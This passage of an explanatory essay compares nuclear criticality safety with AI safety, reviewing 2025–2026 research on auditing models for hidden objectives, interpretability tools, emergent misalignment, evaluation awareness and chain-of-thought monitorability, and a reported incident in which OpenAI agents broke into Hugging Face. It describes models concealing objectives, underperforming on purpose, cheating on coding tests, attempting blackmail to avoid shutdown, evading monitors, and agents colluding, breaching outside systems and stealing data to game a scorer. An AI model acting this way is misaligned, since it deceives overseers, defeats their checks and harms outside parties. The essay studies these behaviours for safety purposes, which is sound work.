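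The criticality record gives both sides some support. People at the plants learned from failure, and processing accidents became much rarer after 1965, although nobody had first worked out how to calculate the probability of an accident. But they already had a good theory of neutrons, so after most accidents investigators could explain what had happened and knew what to change. The record therefore shows that repeated correction can make up for missing facts about a system, but it is much weaker evidence that correction can make up for a missing theory.

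It also shows that a period without accidents can mislead, as it did at Los Alamos and Windscale. Testing and iteration work best when failures appear early and people survive to study them. Kraus has good reason to expect this for many AI failures, because companies release their systems in stages and monitor them in use. This is less likely with a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

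### How tanks and models differ

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Criticality has one agreed measure, k, which decades of experiments have linked to the material's concentration, shape and surroundings. When Westinghouse and the NRC disagreed about the Columbia scrubber, they could argue over whether a k of 0.89 fairly described the danger. AI researchers have no accepted number for how close a model is to causing serious harm, and no limit like k = 1 that separates safe systems from dangerous ones.

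In another respect, developers are better off than the operators of a plant. Operators could not see into a steel tank, but anyone who has a model's weights can read every number in it and copy it exactly. Working out what the numbers mean is difficult. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast modern models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers had put in each number for a reason and could explain what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing the mathematics of a trained model does not provide such an explanation, just as knowing quantum physics would not help someone understand how the gears in a car's differential let two wheels turn at different speeds.

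One rough guess is that research on how to read AI models is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* questions whether the large blocks of trained numbers are what makes these systems hard to understand or control, which matters because some people propose building AI from other components. With tanks, the problem was usually getting access to the contents. Once investigators at Windscale had drawn off the liquid, a laboratory could measure its plutonium content by established methods. AI developers already have access to a model's numbers but lack an established method for analysing them.

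Models also differ from tanks because they can process the wording of a test and may behave differently if they recognise one, so repeating the test can repeat the error. A sample from a tank could be unrepresentative, as at Mayak in 1968, but the plan to take a sample had no effect on the tank's contents. In the accident record, the closest parallel to a model that behaves differently under test is the engineer who falsified the log at Mayak in 1960.

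### What favourable geometry would mean

After that accident, Mayak installed a holding vessel that was safe whatever anyone wrote in the log. The equivalent for AI would be a design that is safe across all the internal states a model might plausibly have. If s is the model's internal state, d the design of the system around it, and H(s, d) the worst harm the model could do in that design, the condition is

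H(s, d) ≤ acceptable harm, for every plausible s

In Demski and Garrabrant's simplified problem, one could meet this condition by connecting the program to a printer with no 0 key. Nobody would have to understand the code or watch it run. A realistic version might be a model that has no network connection and can only choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged harmless. The model might choose badly, but whatever its aims, it could do no more harm than the worst answer on the list.

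A pipe's width can guarantee safety because k∞ has an upper limit for any given fissile solution. No comparable limit is known for what an AI system could achieve through a given connection to the world, so a designer would have to allow for capabilities that testers had not seen. Demski and Garrabrant propose some useful checks for this under the name "robustness to scale". One is to consider what would happen if the system became much better at optimising. Another is to avoid designs that depend on one part being able to outsmart another.

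Kraus's monitoring proposal has trouble with the second check because it uses cheap models to watch more capable ones. Such monitoring is more like the gamma-ray surveys at Columbia than a narrow vessel. It may well catch a lot, but it protects people only if the cheap model can recognise what the more capable one is doing. Kraus's other suggestions, such as tighter security around model weights and biological laboratories, depend less on what a model is like inside, because they remove some of the ways any model could do damage.

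Designs like these can fail in the same ways as narrow vessels. At Y-12, solution was safe in the pipes but not in the drum it ran into. Similarly, a model that is harmless when it can only choose from a short list of answers may not be harmless after someone connects it to email. At Novosibirsk, the vessel walls bulged over many years while the drawings stayed the same. An AI system's permissions could also widen gradually as people make exceptions for convenience.

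Narrow vessels were more expensive for plants and awkward to clean. Comparable limits on an AI model would be a greater sacrifice, because much of a model's usefulness comes from letting it write programs, search for information and operate other software. A company that wants those uses has to give the model more ways to cause harm, so it has more need to know what the model is like inside.

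## 2025 and 2026: how much can be learned about a model's internal state

Russo and colleagues tested their radiation surveys on samples of known mass. AI researchers can similarly test alignment audits, which search trained models for undesired aims or behaviours. They plant an aim or behaviour in a model and see whether somebody else can find it.

### Audits with a known answer

Companies often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. They first trained it on invented documents about odd biases in how reward models supposedly score answers, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They then trained it to exploit some of these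 biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second step, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and examining patterns inside the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. One failure is weak evidence that conversation isn't enough, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

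People can play this kind of game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model, a copy of Meta's open model Llama 3.3, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and behaves normally with everyone else.

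The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers gave each model either a milder or a stricter form of extra training against disclosure. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two forms of extra training.

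The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It finished each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
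|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model that makes the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Helper model that supplies the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal calculations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

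The three best tools required no access to the model's internals. They worked mainly by producing a wide variety of prompts, which the investigator rarely did by itself. When the investigator had a text-continuation tool but no helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of its attempts.

The target's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained with documents and milder extra training, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and stricter extra training. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

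At rates like these, finding nothing is only modest evidence that a model is clean. Suppose, in an invented example, that one model in ten has a hidden trait and that the investigator never reports a trait that isn't there. If it finds 58% of hidden traits, a clean audit lowers the chance that this model has one from 10% to about 4.5%:

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

If it finds only 22%, the chance falls to about 8%. Repeating the audit helps if the failures are unrelated, but a second attempt with the same tool may well miss the trait for the same reason as the first. Surveyors at Y-12 had this problem when they kept measuring a filter in the same place.

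A developer auditing a new model would also have a harder task in one respect, because the AuditBench investigator was told that its target had a planted behaviour. It could also be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. But the investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

Nobody knows whether planted traits are easier or harder to find than those that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour makes a small change to a model that researchers can often recognise. An aim that emerged gradually over the whole of training might not leave such a compact trace. But they also trained their models specifically not to confess, and a model with an accidental trait might reveal it the first time it is asked directly. Their success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they are a poor estimate of how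 often an audit would find a real problem.

### Reading the numbers inside a model

Every layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token of text (a word or part of a word). Researchers interpret such a list, h, in two common ways.

A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and find weights w and a constant b for which the score

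w · h + b

is high for one group and low for the other. They can then compute the score for new text. A probe depends on its examples, so one fitted to obvious lies may not respond to a subtle one.

A sparse autoencoder, the best-known method for finding separate features, needs no labels. It learns a large collection of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and describes each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

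h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly every f equal to zero

Researchers work out what a direction stands for by looking at the text that activates it. They might find one direction for legal language and another for errors in computer code.

In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders helped little with any group of models. They did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In the easiest group, the investigator found this bias in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight with an autoencoder, which revealed features for regulation and criticism of government. But with each of two prompting tools, the investigator found it in 15.

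One model had been trained to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder produced a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The clue was of little use because the investigator did not know what it implied, just as staff at Columbia had records of thick deposits but did not suspect the scrubber. Sheshadri and colleagues also altered activations to make the models more honest, but their answers then often included confessions to faults the models did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

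### Words that a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another way to read activations, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a given list of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

The derivative measures how much a small change in the layer's activations, h, would change the final layer's activations at the same token or any later one. It is averaged over 1,000 texts to remove effects specific to one context. Multiplying h by this average, J, and then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to words gives a ranked list of words.

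In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared just before it answered. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. This replacement is stronger evidence than the appearance of a matching word because it shows that the component affected the answer.

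They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part they could read with the lens and a remainder. The readable part held only 6 or 7% of the variation in a typical representation. But swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The part of the model's activity that the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations in any layer examined. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other routine processing, so this doesn't mean that 90% of a model's aims are hidden. Suppressing the readable part gives a better idea of what it does. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text or pick out a fact from it, but with the strongest suppression it failed nearly every question that needed two linked steps of reasoning.

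The lens could therefore miss a habit that requires no deliberate reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues say it might miss a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour. The lens also reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers.

The researchers tried the lens on the model from the 2025 audit, which had a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The difference is clear, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have had to notice them in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and guess what they meant.

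A second test looked for signs of deception in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in earlier research by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens. When they made the response begin with "I", these words were common in the cheating model, even for a harmless request to write a credit-card number checker, and almost absent from a comparison model. The lens showed nothing unusual on requests that did not involve code, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the signal.

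Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as signs of deceptive intent. But many of the words had already appeared after the first stage of training, which used documents about cheating, and before the model had practised cheating on real tasks. Some of the signal may therefore reflect what the model had learned about itself from the documents. The lens can show that a concept is active without showing whether the model will act on it.

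### Effects that the training data do not reveal

The cheating model also shows why a full record of training can mislead. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it learned first from documents describing particular ways to cheat, then from practice on the kind of coding tasks that Anthropic uses in training. It became broadly misaligned, behaving badly in ways nobody had trained. Further safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned when working on coding tasks as an agent.

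Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues described it in a study first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The trained model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, to about 20% of a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

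In one control, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. In another, a model trained on the same flawed code did not become misaligned either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A developer could not have predicted the outcome from only a correct inventory of the data, such as "6,000 programs with security flaws".

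Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up another model's preference from sequences of numbers, an effect that would be even harder to spot in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate the sequences. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers in the required format, then trained a "student", which had started as a copy of the same underlying model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

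The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on flawed code. They also filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students of this teacher gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different underlying models. This suggests that the numbers carried no message that any reader could decode. They moved the student's weights towards the teacher's because both models had started with the same weights. A developer would have to know which model had produced the data to assess the risk, since reading every line would reveal nothing wrong. It is unclear how strong the effect is in commercial training, where such data would be mixed with much other data.

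These experiments weaken the case for judging a model from its data, though they don't rule out a future theory that would make this possible. Judging from the controls in both studies, such a theory would have to account for the purpose implied by the examples and the relation between the two models.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well in every test may do so partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by looking for statements about being tested in the model's written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A rise may mean that a model recognises more tests, mentions them more often, or both.

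Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such recognition affects behaviour. In their invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an office assistant with email access. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. They then suppressed the activations for "fake", "fictional" and related words and repeated the runs.

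| | Normal activations | Recognition of a test suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

With no failures in 180 independent runs, a tester could normally be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1.7%. That bound applied to the model when it could tell it was in a test, but not when this recognition was suppressed, and a real office might be more like the suppressed condition.

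The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. The 7% figure is not an estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in real use, because the researchers had changed its activations and designed the scenario to elicit blackmail. The experiment shows that evaluation awareness can prevent ordinary testing from revealing a tendency, which makes the rise to 20.6% more worrying.

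### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies use other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text is much easier to interpret than activations, but a model can also reason without writing the steps down, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it calculated 3² − 2 while copying a sentence.

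On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

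OpenAI stresses that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card, the longer safety document published with the model, that also reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, some of which do not encourage evasion. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

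OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings may be true, since a model can behave better while revealing less about why. But they are not fully independent, because if a check relies partly on a model's written reasoning, less revealing reasoning could lower the number of flags even if behaviour stayed the same. Checks on the model's actions would avoid this problem if the harm is visible in those actions.

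There are still reasons to think monitoring will catch some misbehaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues' results fit that view. Suppressing the readable activations harmed Sonnet 4.5's mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The model apparently relied partly on the written steps, and a model that needs to write to solve a problem leaves more for a monitor to read.

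That advantage may not last if model designs change. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more calculation between written words. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning from its text, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its chain of thought.

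### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts so far to infer what real agents were trying to do in a case where no one had set up the answer in advance.

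OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in this way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

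METR concluded that the agents had broken into the company and taken private data mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Someone who knew only about the break-in and the theft might have supposed that the aim was to get the data for its own sake or to steal answers to the test. METR's researchers had AI programs read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each had expressed.

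| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis put the scorer first for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier records first for about 30%.

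A mistaken belief also shaped what the agents did. They had already worked out the answers the test required, but by a route the instructions did not allow. They inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew that the agents wanted a high score, and knew how the scorer worked, would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. Predicting the attack required knowing both what they wanted and what they believed, as the expected utility formula implies.

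As evidence for these motives, METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. In the reasoning, agents wrote openly about cheating and acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They would probably have left this out if they had been tailoring the text to look good to a human reader.

But the material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it and had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. METR found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. The counts in the table are therefore less exact than they look, although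 errors would have to be very widespread to overturn the 97.

The lasting dispositions behind the motives are harder to identify. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and described this as altruistic. They may have learned a general tendency to help other agents, or they may have been following what looked like instructions. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. Other agents had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. These explanations fit many of the same messages but predict different behaviour in other settings, for instance if a group of agents asked one to give up a task it could still complete.

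Investigators could try to separate them by putting the same model in new situations, much as the Windscale investigators experimented with their plastic replica. METR could do this with Sol, but not with the internal research model that accounted for the other 95% or so of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.
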